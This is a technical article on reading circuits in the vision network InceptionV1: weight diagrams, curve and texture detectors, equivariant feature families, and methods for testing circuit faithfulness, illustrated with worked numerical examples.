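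To draw a diagram, researchers choose a neuron, rank its input channels by the size of their weights, and show the weight grids for the top few side by side. They label each channel with its feature visualization. *Visualizing Weights* compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the analyst must invent variable names. As in code, a badly chosen name can make correctly read weights look as if they compute something else.

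Where a bottleneck separates two neurons, researchers multiply the weights on either side of it. If A_ik is the weight from input channel i to bottleneck channel k, and B_kj(d) is the weight from there to the output neuron, the combined weight is

E_ij(d) = Σ_k A_ik · B_kj(d)

This leaves out the bottleneck's ReLU, so E describes an input's effect only while the relevant bottleneck channels stay active. The researchers call the results expanded weights, and they calculate them across several layers in the same way, replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one.

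Expanding the weights sometimes reveals a simpler pattern. Neuron 208 of mixed3b detects a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs are neurons in mixed3a that detect black and white on one side and colour on the other, so a diagram of these connections is confusing. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that the connections together respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

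The remaining difficulty is the number of channels. Researchers often find that many of a neuron's inputs have nearly the same spatial pattern of weights, so they group the inputs with a technique called non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF. With two groups, it approximates the weights as

W_ij(d) ≈ C_i1 · S_1j(d) + C_i2 · S_2j(d)

C_i1 is the share of channel i in the first group, and S_1j(d) is the grid of weights from the whole group to neuron j. The circuits researchers use a one-sided version, in which the shares must be positive but the grids may contain negative numbers. A group is then a plain sum of channels, which one can visualize like a single neuron, and its grid still shows where the group excites or inhibits neuron j. With three groups, one small colour image can show a neuron's weights, with red, green and blue for the three grids.

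Grouping also has drawbacks. A group can mix several meanings, just as a neuron can, and the ReLU acts on neurons, not on groups. If every neuron in a layer has its own set of groups, the separate diagrams are also hard to combine into a picture of the network.

### Curves from smaller curves

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each late one. Olah and colleagues found that when the two have the same orientation, the grid contains a band of strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by zeros or small negative weights. At each point along the arc, the early detector excites the late one when it responds to a short piece of curve running in the right direction. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

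In an invented example, a late detector has five positions along an arc. At each position, it has a weight of +0.5 from the matching early detector and −0.5 from the opposite one, and its bias is −1. Suppose that a curve and its mirror image pass through the same five positions, which is roughly true of a short, gentle arc. Each early detector has an activity of 1 for its own curve, 0 for the opposite curve and 0.4 for a straight line.

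| Picture | Excitation | Inhibition | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 5 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reversed curve | 0 | 5 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | −2.5 − 1 = −3.5 | 0 |
| Straight line | 5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 | 5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

A curve that covers only three of the positions gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, a weak response. The values before the ReLU are in the same order as those of the photographs the researchers sampled for 3b:379.

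The negative weights also keep the neuron from firing on dense textures such as fish scales, which might contain curves of both orientations at all five positions. For such a texture, the sum is 2.5 − 2.5 − 1 = −1, so the neuron does not fire. Without the negative weights, the sum would be 1.5, as high as for a clean curve. The inhibition may also explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b lack the echoes of those in mixed3a.

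In the real weights, if an early and a late detector differ slightly in angle, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the two line up better. The grids for a curve at another angle are roughly rotated copies of these.

The layer before mixed3a, conv2d2, contains two kinds of neuron that the later curve detectors use. One kind responds to several small curves nested inside each other, and *Curve Detectors* suggests that these neurons help the later detectors accept a wide range of radii. The other kind responds to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it. Its use partly explains the short perpendicular strokes in the later detectors' feature visualizations, but not why the network learned to use these neurons.

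The neurons that take strong input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and surfaces that curve in three dimensions. They use the curve detectors as expected, for instance by combining curves at different angles into a circle. This is useful evidence for the label "curve detector" because it doesn't depend on choosing the right test pictures. If 3b:379 detected clocks instead, it would be odd for a spiral detector to take strong input from it.

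Olah and colleagues also argued from the weights that the curve detectors have no second function, since they saw no incoming connections that suggested another cause of firing. But they said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, so the argument rules out a second stimulus that acts through a few large weights, but not one that acts through many small ones. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Curve Circuits* by writing the weights from scratch and checking whether the result still detected curves.

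### Fine texture next to coarse texture

People can fairly easily guess that a network will build curves out of smaller curves, and someone who expects an algorithm may find it in the weights too readily. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons that the researchers had not expected. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other. In photographs, they often fire where a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's head feathers, stands in front of a blurred background. They also fire at changes in texture where there is no boundary between objects.

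Each of these detectors has its own orientation, which a network could produce in at least two ways. The previous layer might already contain simpler, oriented detectors for the same change in texture, much as mixed3a contains simpler curve detectors. Or the earlier neurons might detect fine and coarse texture regardless of direction, and the orientation might come entirely from how the weights are arranged. The detectors would respond to pictures in the same way in both cases, so we can only tell which is true by examining the weights.

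Most of the strong weights from conv2d2 to neuron 110 of mixed3a come from two sets of neurons. One set excites neuron 110 on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other detectors use the same two sets, arranged at different angles. One set responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, which supports the second explanation.

The researchers then used NMF to check whether the two sets were real. Six detectors receive 6 × 192 × 9 = 10,368 weights from the 192 channels of conv2d2, since each pair of neurons has a 3×3 grid of weights. Two groups are enough to describe the main pattern with fewer than 500 numbers: a share in each group for every channel, and two grids for every detector. Feature visualization showed fine texture for one group and coarse texture for the other. The researchers also measured each group's response to artificial patterns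 of a single frequency at different rotations. Both responses depended on frequency and varied little with rotation, as the explanation requires.

In a simplified layout with two halves, suppose fine texture has a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and coarse texture has the opposite weights. Fur on the left and a blurred wall on the right give 1 + 1 = 2. Fur everywhere gives 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a blurred wall everywhere. Swapping the two sides gives −2. The neuron responds to the change from fine to coarse texture, not to either texture alone, and rotating the layout gives a detector for another direction.

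One reservation is that the bottleneck before these neurons already forces their weights through a small number of channels, which may make the two groups look cleaner. The researchers raised this concern and addressed it by finding similar groups in networks without the bottleneck. Another is that one input, neuron 181 of conv2d2, fits less well. It already responds to a contrast between textures, so it could have passed on its own orientation. Its weights instead resemble those of the fine-texture group, perhaps because fine texture excites it more strongly.

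The next layer, mixed3b, mainly uses these detectors to find the boundaries of objects. Of its 20 neurons with the strongest overall weights from them, eight help to detect boundaries. Neuron 345, for example, detects vertical boundaries by combining changes in texture with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. A change in texture across a vertical line excites it whichever side has the fine detail. For some neurons, a change in texture in the middle of an object is inhibitory, because it suggests that there isn't one continuous object.

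Neuron 345 is also a good example of how expanded weights can mislead. Take one neuron in conv2d2 that responds to fine texture on the left. It has a weight of, say, +1 to detector A, which responds to fine detail on the left, and −1 to detector B, which responds to fine detail on the right. The boundary neuron has a weight of +1 from both. Multiplying along each path and adding gives

1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0

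so fine texture on the left seems to have no effect on the boundary neuron. But when that texture is present, A has a value of 1, while the ReLU turns B's value of −1 into 0. The boundary neuron therefore receives 1. The two paths matter in different pictures, and the expanded weight adds them together as if they always worked at once. *Visualizing Weights* shows this cancellation in InceptionV1 itself, and suggests calculating the effect for particular pictures or finding the largest effect that one neuron can have on another. Both methods give up some of the simplicity of reading fixed weights.

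### Dog heads that face left and right

ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 uses many neurons to tell them apart. One circuit, which spans four layers, recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces. Over three layers, one set of neurons responds to parts of left-facing dogs and a mirrored set responds to parts of right-facing ones, and each set inhibits the other. The network then combines the two in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". They were surprised that it was more elaborate than the simplest method, which would be to add up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear.

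To see what the inhibition adds, let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one. If inhibition is as strong as excitation, the two pathways compute

L = max(0, l − r)

R = max(0, r − l)

and a final neuron that adds them gives L + R, which is the difference between l and r without its sign. It responds to a clear case of either kind and stays silent when both are equally strong at the same place. This resembles the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both". The inhibition in the real network need not be so evenly matched, and Olah and colleagues say only that the circuit has some XOR-like properties.

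The positions of the weights support this account. A head excites the neurons for a head with a neck only when it is on the correct side. In the last step, the region where a head excites the final neuron extends in one direction for left-facing heads and in the other for right-facing heads, so the snouts meet at about the same point. This arrangement would be unnecessary if the network only counted the parts of a dog.

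Still, the dog-head circuit has weaker support than the curve circuit. Its nodes are complicated features, and Olah and colleagues didn't test them on nearly as wide a range of drawings and photographs as they used for curves. Eyes, snouts and fur can also influence the final head detectors through more direct routes that bypass the two pathways, and they don't say how much each route contributes to the response. They planned to return to the circuit and test their account by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles in the series reports that test. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights of the final step again, with the pattern for left-facing heads flipped for right-facing ones. This confirms the symmetry but doesn't show how much the network depends on it.

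### Cars from windows and wheels

A neuron in mixed4c detects cars using features from the previous layer. Its weights are strongly positive for window detectors at the top of the grid and for wheel detectors at the bottom. This circuit is the easiest of the four to follow because the weights match how a car looks from the side.

That is also a reason for caution, since a researcher could have picked windows and wheels from a long list of inputs because they made sense. *Visualizing Weights* describes a method that avoids this choice. For each position in the grid, the method treats the weights from all the input channels as one direction in the earlier layer and optimizes a picture for that direction. For a car neuron, the pictures show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. The method works less well if one position responds to several very different things, because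 a single picture will probably show only one of them.

The next layer is harder to read because the network spreads the car feature over several dog neurons. The car neuron has strong positive weights to these neurons, so in a diagram that labels them "dog", a car seems to count as evidence of a dog.

The diagram makes more sense if its nodes are directions. If the car neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 to two dog neurons, we can call the direction made of 0.6 of the first dog neuron plus 0.8 of the second the car feature of the new layer. By the formula for edges between directions, the weight from the car neuron to this feature is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. At this level, the circuit passes "car" from one layer to the next. But a dog that excites only the first dog neuron, with strength 1, would also register as 0.6 of a car. Later layers need other information to correct this, such as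 features that are active for dogs but not for cars.

The right nodes for reading weights can change from one layer to the next. The weights into the car neuron make sense neuron by neuron, but the weights out of it don't. The researchers could work out the right direction because they had found a clean car neuron one layer earlier. Without such a neuron, a reader of the weights has no obvious place to start.

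### What the diagrams leave out

The researchers chose the examples for all four circuits, in some cases for their clarity. Olah and colleagues say they selected four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, with clean weights, to show as simply as possible how early curve detectors connect to late ones. They did the same for a circuit of colour detectors, and warned that other neurons in that family have more complicated connections. This is a sensible way to explain a pattern, but it makes the published diagrams poor evidence of how neat circuits usually are.

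The diagrams also omit most of the weights. A diagram with the grids for ten input channels shows 250 of the 6,400 weights that lead into 3b:379, or about 4 percent. These may well be the largest, but small weights can add up. In the invented curve detector above, a hundred further weights of 0.02 from active inputs would add 2 to the sum, enough to make the neuron fire at a straight line. If half of them were negative, they would cancel out. We can't tell which of these happens from the size of the individual weights, because it depends on which inputs are active together.

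*Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much this long tail of small weights matters, but it gives polysemantic neurons as a reason to think it could matter a great deal. If a layer stores many features on shared neurons, part of what a neuron does may be spread thinly over many connections, and some weights may exist only to cancel interference from others. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a related problem in language models. Weights would be the natural basis for an account of a network that holds for every input, but polysemantic neurons complicate this because they contribute to different features in different contexts.

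One response is to train networks in which most weights are zero, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Each neuron then had only a few connections. They cut the models down to the parts needed for several simple tasks. The remaining parts often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, joined by a few easily interpreted connections. This is good evidence that a network can be trained so that people can read it by hand. It provides little evidence about the small weights of an ordinary network such as InceptionV1, because training with few connections may lead to different circuits.

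Reading weights by hand also takes a lot of work. Olah and colleagues based their claims about features on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, and the ten curve detectors that took months to study are about a thousandth of InceptionV1. A glance may be enough to tell what a family of neurons detects, at least in early layers, but it is less likely to show how the network computes it, because a simple account of a circuit is most likely to be wrong about details such as the small weights, the lost ReLUs and the inputs that don't fit.

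## Patterns that recur across circuits

Ten neurons take several months to study, so nobody could study all of InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. The curve detectors suggest a way to reduce the work, because they are nearly the same detector at ten different angles. Someone who understands one of them and how its weights change with the angle understands most of what the other nine do.

Olah and colleagues use "family" for a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, and "motif" for an abstract pattern of connections that recurs in many circuits. "Motif" comes from systems biology, where researchers look for small wiring patterns that recur in networks of genes or nerve cells. The 2020 essay names three motifs: equivariance, unioning over cases, and superposition. Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits,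 since understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it.

### Equivariance

A function f is equivariant under a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set and every input x,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

On the left, g changes the picture and the network then computes its features. On the right, the network computes the features of the original picture and g then rearranges them. The two results must be equal. Convolution is the standard example. If a picture shifts right, the responses in every channel shift right with it, apart from small effects of pooling and the picture's edges.

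InceptionV1's designers built in that symmetry, but not rotational symmetry. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues apply the same definition to the curve detectors. The function f takes the picture around one position and returns ten numbers, one for each detector. On the left side of the equation, g turns the picture by 36 degrees, and on the right side it moves each number to the next detector in the family. After ten steps, both the picture and the numbers are back where they started.

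A feature f is invariant under rotation if rotating the image x doesn't change its response, so f(g · x) = f(x) for any rotation g. A circle detector is roughly invariant under rotation.

The equation holds only approximately for the real curve detectors. The ten neurons leave gaps at some angles, and a square grid of weights maps exactly onto itself only when rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees, so a network can't contain ten perfectly rotated copies of one filter.

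### The kinds of family

Rotated families, whose members detect the same pattern at different angles, are especially common in early layers. A family of curve detectors has to cover 360 degrees, but a family of line detectors only has to cover 180 because a line looks the same after half a turn. Detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees.

Neurons also form families that vary in hue. Some detect one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, and the network has versions of them for different hues as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Colour contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and angle. Moving the hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps the two sides, which has the same effect as turning the detector by 180 degrees. Six hues at eight angles therefore make 48 combinations but only 24 different detectors.

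Features also recur at different scales, usually in different layers. Small circle detectors appear in earlier layers than large ones, so together they only loosely fit the definition of a family as a set of features within one layer.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, or for a person on either side of an animal. Olah and colleagues therefore also call equivariance a structural phenomenon, meaning a regularity at the scale of whole layers. The shift from rotation to mirroring probably reflects the training photographs, since even upright pictures contain edges at every angle, but they often show dogs facing left or right and rarely show them upside down.

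Some families fit the definition loosely. InceptionV1 has versions of the same dog-head feature for short and long snouts, and similar pairs for humans and dogs. A network trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs, has neurons that differ in camera perspective. No simple operation on a photograph lengthens a dog's snout, and snout lengths don't cycle back to the start as angles do. Olah and colleagues argue that these cases are essentially the same phenomenon. That seems a reasonable way to organise features, but we can't use the equation to test it because nobody has defined what g does to the picture.

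### Three types of equivariant circuit

If features come in rotated copies, the weights between them should also come in rotated copies. Olah and colleagues sort such circuits by whether the inputs, the outputs or both are rotated copies of one another.

High-low frequency detectors form an invariant-to-equivariant circuit because their inputs have no direction, and only the arrangement of the weights rotates from one detector to the next. Neurons that detect a person beside an animal follow the same pattern, but their weights are mirrored rather than rotated. Human detectors excite these neurons on the side where the person should be and inhibit them on the other, while dog detectors, among others, do the reverse.

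An equivariant-to-invariant circuit removes the direction again. In one example, detectors for a contrast between green and purple feed two neurons, one for a green centre in purple surroundings and one for a purple centre in green. At the right edge of a green spot, green lies on the left and purple on the right, so the green-centre neuron needs a "green on the left" detector at its right edge. A simplified version of both circuits fits in one table, which gives the side of the weight grid that is positive:

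| Direction of the oriented neuron | Grid shared with fine texture, or with the purple-centre neuron | Grid shared with coarse texture, or with the green-centre neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture or green on the left | Left | Right |
| Fine texture or green at the top | Top | Bottom |
| Fine texture or green on the right | Right | Left |
| Fine texture or green at the bottom | Bottom | Top |

The oriented neurons are the outputs of the texture circuit and the inputs of the colour circuit. If each circuit's weights are written as a matrix with inputs as rows and outputs as columns, one matrix is the transpose of the other. Olah and colleagues found this relation in the real weights.

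The network also reuses such patterns at different sizes. One arrangement of weights combines small curve detectors into a small circle detector, and large curve detectors into a large one. Another combines detectors for curves that face away from the middle, also at two sizes.

When both inputs and outputs form families, the circuit is equivariant-to-equivariant, and each weight depends on how the two features relate to each other. The connections from early to late curve detectors are of this type. A toy version has four early and four late detectors at right angles to each other, with a weight of +1 for the same orientation, −1 for the opposite one and 0 otherwise:

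| | Early 0° | Early 90° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 0° | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Late 90° | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Late 180° | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Late 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose a curve gives the early detectors activities of (3, 1, 1, 0), where the third number is a weak echo on the opposite side. The sums for the late detectors are 3 − 1 = 2, 1 − 0 = 1, 1 − 3 = −2 and 0 − 1 = −1. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which removes the echo and leaves an output of (2, 1, 0, 0).

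Turning the picture 90 degrees moves each early activity one place along, to (0, 3, 1, 1). The sums are 0 − 1 = −1, 3 − 1 = 2, 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 3 = −2, so the output is (0, 2, 1, 0). This is the earlier output moved one place along, as equivariance requires.

The example works because of a rule about the weights. Let T(a) be the neuron that follows a in its family. Then for every early neuron a and late neuron b,

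W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

When the image rotates, the activity of a moves to T(a), and the weight from T(a) to T(b) is the same as the weight from a to b. T(b) therefore receives the same input that b received before. The rule also requires neurons in the same family to have equal biases. In a convolutional network, each entry of the table is a grid of weights, which must rotate with the neurons.

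One irregular weight is enough to break the symmetry. If the weight from the early 270° detector to the late 90° detector were −0.5 instead of −1, the first picture would still give (2, 1, 0, 0), but the turned picture would give (0, 2.5, 1, 0).

The same rule applies to colour if T is a step around the colour wheel. In one circuit, colour detectors excite later detectors for the same hue, inhibit those for slightly different hues, and connect to those for very different hues with weights near zero. Neurons that respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, have more complicated weights. A circuit can also treat two symmetries differently. Line detectors respond more strongly when the colour changes across the line, whatever the hues are, so their circuit preserves the angle but discards the hue.

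### Unioning over cases

The dog-head circuit, which detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately before combining them, is the standard example of unioning over cases. A simpler one appears in the second layer of InceptionV1. Many first-layer neurons are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge with, say, dark on the left and light on the right. They nearly always have a partner with the opposite weights. If s is the weighted sum for one filter, then the sum for its partner is −s. A neuron in the next layer that adds the two outputs computes

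max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

An edge with s = 3 gives an output of 3, and so does the same edge with dark and light swapped, for which s = −3. Adding the two filters' weights together before applying a ReLU would give s − s = 0 for both edges, so the network has to detect the two cases separately before combining them.

This motif overlaps with equivariance. The two filters form a small family, and adding them makes an equivariant-to-invariant circuit. But the cases a network combines don't have to be transformed copies of each other, so it could combine quite different views of an object in the same way.

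### Why families might form

Researchers noticed copied features before the circuits programme. *Harmonic Networks* (2016) points out that many first-layer filters in convolutional networks are rotated, scaled and shifted copies of one another. It proposes building rotation into the network so that the network doesn't have to learn each copy.

A recent theorem explains why training might produce such copies when nobody builds them in. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network that is equivariant as a whole, such as a classifier that gives a photograph and its mirror image the same scores. Mirroring all of the classifier's first-layer filters has the same effect as mirroring the picture, so the altered network computes the same function as the original. The theorem assumes that the network is identifiable,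 which roughly means that, once neurons that do nothing or duplicate others are removed, two sets of weights can compute the same function only if they differ by a reordering of the hidden neurons. Mirroring the filters must therefore be equivalent to reordering them, so every filter is either its own mirror image or has a mirrored partner. A similar argument covers the later layers.

Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs. In the second half of training, they added a penalty for treating a picture and its mirror image differently, but didn't impose any structure on the layers. With tanh, a smooth activation function, most first-layer filters were symmetric or paired with a mirrored copy, sometimes with its sign reversed. In a network with eight attention heads, two heads swapped attention patterns when the picture was mirrored.

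The theorem fits InceptionV1 only loosely. Mathematicians have only partial results on whether ReLU networks are identifiable, and the theorem requires exact symmetry. It also shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Because it concerns symmetries of the whole network, it explains mirrored dog-snout detectors better than rotated curve detectors. A network trained on upright photographs rarely needs to recognize upside-down dogs, yet it has curve detectors at every angle.

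### Forcing a network to have rotated copies

If InceptionV1 learns equivariant families of rotated features because they are useful, a network that has to make rotated copies of its features should learn similar features.

Olah and colleagues tested this by training a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. They made the weights obey the rule above so that half the neurons came in 16 rotated copies, and they forced the other half to be rotation-invariant. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found counterparts to several large families: curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors for divots (sharp curves that stick out), and detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction.

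The researchers regard this as a successful prediction and a useful check on whether qualitative research has misled them. It is moderate evidence. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, but the prediction about their content could have failed, because nothing in the design required the network to detect curves or parted fur. However, the researchers identified the matching families by looking at pictures, and didn't report how many families from InceptionV1 failed to reappear.

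They also described the network's test accuracy as "abysmal", but they had not tried to tune it, so the result is weak evidence about whether built-in rotation harms a classifier. Theodosis and Ba (2022), in *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, also compared the first-layer filters of an ordinary network with those of networks that have built-in rotations. The ordinary network had learned at least one filter at two different angles, which they considered wasted computation.

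### Searching for families automatically

The circuits researchers found their families by examining neurons, which is slow and depends on judgement. They sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into groups, but regarded many of the groups as merely convenient categories. Neurons may also be the wrong place to look, since *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that can't be seen by examining single neurons.

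Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search for rotated and mirrored families. Gorton showed InceptionV1 each photograph in 32 versions, at 16 angles with and without a flip, and recorded the activity of mixed3b at the matching point in each version. A group crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that sees only the activity x₀ for the original photograph and has to predict the activity for all 32:

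f = ReLU(W_e x₀ + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f contains the strengths of the learned features and x̂ is the prediction. Training penalises prediction errors and the use of many features at once. Each feature ends up with 32 blocks of numbers that describe how it appears in the layer's activity after each transformation.

Rotating a feature then only requires moving its blocks. With four angles instead of 16, one curve feature might have the blocks (A, B, C, D), and the same feature a quarter turn away would have (B, C, D, A). Compared block by block, the two may look unrelated, but after a shift of one place they match. Gorton measured the similarity of every pair of features at their best alignment:

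S_ij = max over g of cos(f_i, g · f_j)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and f_i stands for all the blocks of feature i. Gorton used these similarities to draw a two-dimensional map of the features. Its distinct clusters largely matched the families the circuits researchers had proposed, while a map from an ordinary sparse autoencoder separated the families less clearly. The blocks also showed each feature's symmetry. A curve feature's blocks matched again only after a full turn, and a line feature's blocks after half a turn.

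This is good support for the hand-made families, since the crosscoder never saw their labels. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is less convincing, because Gorton's similarity measure counts rotated copies as the same and the measure for the ordinary autoencoder doesn't. Some of the difference may therefore come from the measure rather than the dictionary. The method also finds families only for transformations the researcher supplies. Gorton suggested extending it to scale and hue, but tested only rotations and flips, in one layer of one network.

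A group crosscoder needs another block for every transformation. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by learning one set of features that stay the same when the picture is transformed, and a matrix M that maps a layer's activity for one picture to its activity for the rotated picture. For quarter turns, M represents one turn, M² two turns and M³ three. A family then consists of one direction and the directions that M produces from it.

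A single matrix predicted networks' activity on rotated images well. On pictures of simple shapes, it explained 99.3 percent of the variation in a convolutional network's activity, compared with 17.6 percent for a prediction that rotation changes nothing. In a vision transformer, it explained 98.1 percent, but the no-change prediction already explained 95.0 percent, leaving much less to explain. In a transformer for blood-cell images, the matrix explained 88.3 percent and the no-change prediction explained 77.7 percent.

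Erdogan and Lucic then trained simple classifiers to identify properties of each picture from the learned features. These classifiers were more accurate than those trained on features from ordinary autoencoders or group crosscoders, although Erdogan and Lucic's features often reconstructed the layer's activity less accurately. Their features are therefore useful for identifying what a picture contains, but explaining a circuit also requires the activity that a poor reconstruction leaves out. Both automated methods work on one layer at a time, so neither tests whether the weights between families have the matching symmetry.

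There is also no settled way to measure how equivariant a network is. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites evidence that transformers trained on transformed copies of their data can become more equivariant than convolutional networks. But it adds that existing measures require ad hoc decisions or suit only certain transformations and types of data.

### How much families simplify a network

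When families are clean, there can be far fewer weights to understand. Two families of ten neurons each, joined by 5×5 grids of weights, have 100 grids between them, or 2,500 weights. If each grid depends only on the relative angle between the two neurons it connects, apart from the grid's own rotation, ten grids and 250 weights describe them all. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding copies of the same function throughout a program and having to understand it only once.

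*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes families as one of the main hopes for understanding very large models. A big database can be understandable despite its many entries because it is structured, and the same might be true of a network with millions of features. The essay mentions possible families in language models, such as neurons for a particular token in a particular language, but it is explicitly speculative.

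Symmetry reduces the work of studying InceptionV1 mostly in the early layers. Olah and colleagues think that the vast majority of early features vary by rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these, and that a network with the right symmetries built in might make early vision ten times simpler to study. But the first five layers contain only 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the network's total. Even if 100 templates described all of them, about 9,000 neurons would remain in later layers, where rotated families are less common and mirrored pairs can at best halve the work. Convolution reduces the work far more, since one neuron in mixed3b already covers 784 positions.

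Some families also lack a neuron at a certain angle, and in others one neuron has slightly different connections from the rest. A description that gives one template and a list of angles leaves out these exceptions, so finding out what each neuron computes still requires checking its weights. This takes much less time than working out ten circuits from scratch.

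## Rebuilding, pruning and patching circuits

Olah and colleagues predicted that anyone who understands a circuit will know what happens when its weights change. Test pictures and weight diagrams can't check this prediction because they leave the network unchanged. Other researchers have written weights from scratch, deleted connections, and replaced the activity of parts of a network to see how much of its behaviour remains.

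### A curve circuit written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Nick Cammarata and others describe a network that detects curves using weights they set themselves instead of training. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, according to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). These neurons detect large curves by combining lines and smaller curves, as InceptionV1 does. The network has about 50,000 weights. Olah calls it a "clean room" reimplementation, a term from software for rebuilding a program without copying the original code.

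The researchers then showed the same drawn curves to the hand-written detectors and to those in InceptionV1. The two sets responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations, but the hand-written detectors are less robust to changes in colour and texture.

This is good evidence that the algorithm the researchers read from the weights can detect curves, because the rebuilt network would probably have failed if they had missed an essential step. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 works the same way, because different weights can produce the same responses. InceptionV1 might use a hundred small weights to do what the rebuilt network does with five large ones, and testing both on drawings of curves would not reveal the difference. Researchers have to change InceptionV1 itself to find out what it depends on.

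Olah's talk also describes a similar edit to the dog-head circuit. When the researchers removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This result fits the account of separate pathways for the two directions, but the edit doesn't test whether the pathways inhibit each other.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Most later studies keep a small part of the network working, disable the rest, and measure what remains. Let m be a measure of performance on some set of pictures, such as the average score for the correct class. Then m(full) is the result for the whole network, m(C) is the result when only circuit C works, and m(empty) is the result when nothing does. A common definition of faithfulness is

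faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

To test completeness, researchers instead disable the circuit, leave everything else working, and put the result into the same formula in place of m(C). If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, the formula should give a value close to 0.

Suppose that a network gives pictures of zebras an average zebra score of 10, and that the score falls to 2 when every component is disabled. With only the circuit working, the score is 8, so the circuit's faithfulness is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. With only the rest of the network working, the score is 6, which gives (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. The circuit is fairly faithful, but it is far from complete because half of the behaviour survives without it. The network must therefore have other ways to recognise zebras.

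Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit alone scored 12, the formula would give 1.25. This might mean that the parts left out of the circuit had been lowering the full network's score, but it also means that the circuit does not behave like the full network.

Not all studies use this ratio. Żukowska and colleagues only set a limit on the drop in performance, and others report accuracy or a correlation. A claim that a circuit is "90 percent faithful" therefore needs an explanation of what the researchers measured.

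### The choice of replacement activity

Disabling a component means replacing its activity with another value, because later neurons still add up whatever reaches them. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x + y − 5), where x comes from inside the circuit and y from outside it. If x is 3 and y is 4 for some picture, the output is 2. If we replace y with zero, the output is max(0, 3 − 5) = 0, and the circuit seems to have failed. If we instead replace y with its average over many pictures, and that average is also 4, the output is still 2 and the same circuit seems perfect.

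Setting a component's activity to zero is simple, but the component may never have zero activity in normal use, so the network may fail because its input is strange. Replacing the activity with its average keeps the component's usual contribution and removes only its variation. Activation patching instead uses the component's activity on another picture. If that picture differs from the original only in the object of interest, patching removes information about the object and little else. The circuit then only has to account for the difference between the two pictures, because the replaced parts still supply whatever the pictures have in common.

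Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much the choice of replacement values matters in four small image networks. They first found circuits by replacing the other components with zeros or averages. They then checked whether each circuit's output would stay close to the full network's for every replacement value that a continuous range of inputs could produce. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits passed, depending on the network and the replacement method.

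Another test covered small changes to the picture itself, with the replacement value fixed at zero. Circuits found from sample pictures stayed close to the full network across the whole range of changes in only 10 to 47 percent of cases. This test is much harder than the usual one because a circuit fails if it does badly at any single point in the range.

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a neural network can output, to find circuits that pass. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network and had the verifier prove a limit on the difference between their outputs. They removed components only when the proof still held, and the resulting circuits passed every time and were about the same size as the ordinary ones. Finding a circuit with proofs for the replacement test took about 90 minutes in the network for CIFAR-10, the set of tiny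 photographs, compared with a fraction of a second without proofs. Verifiers can't yet handle large modern networks.

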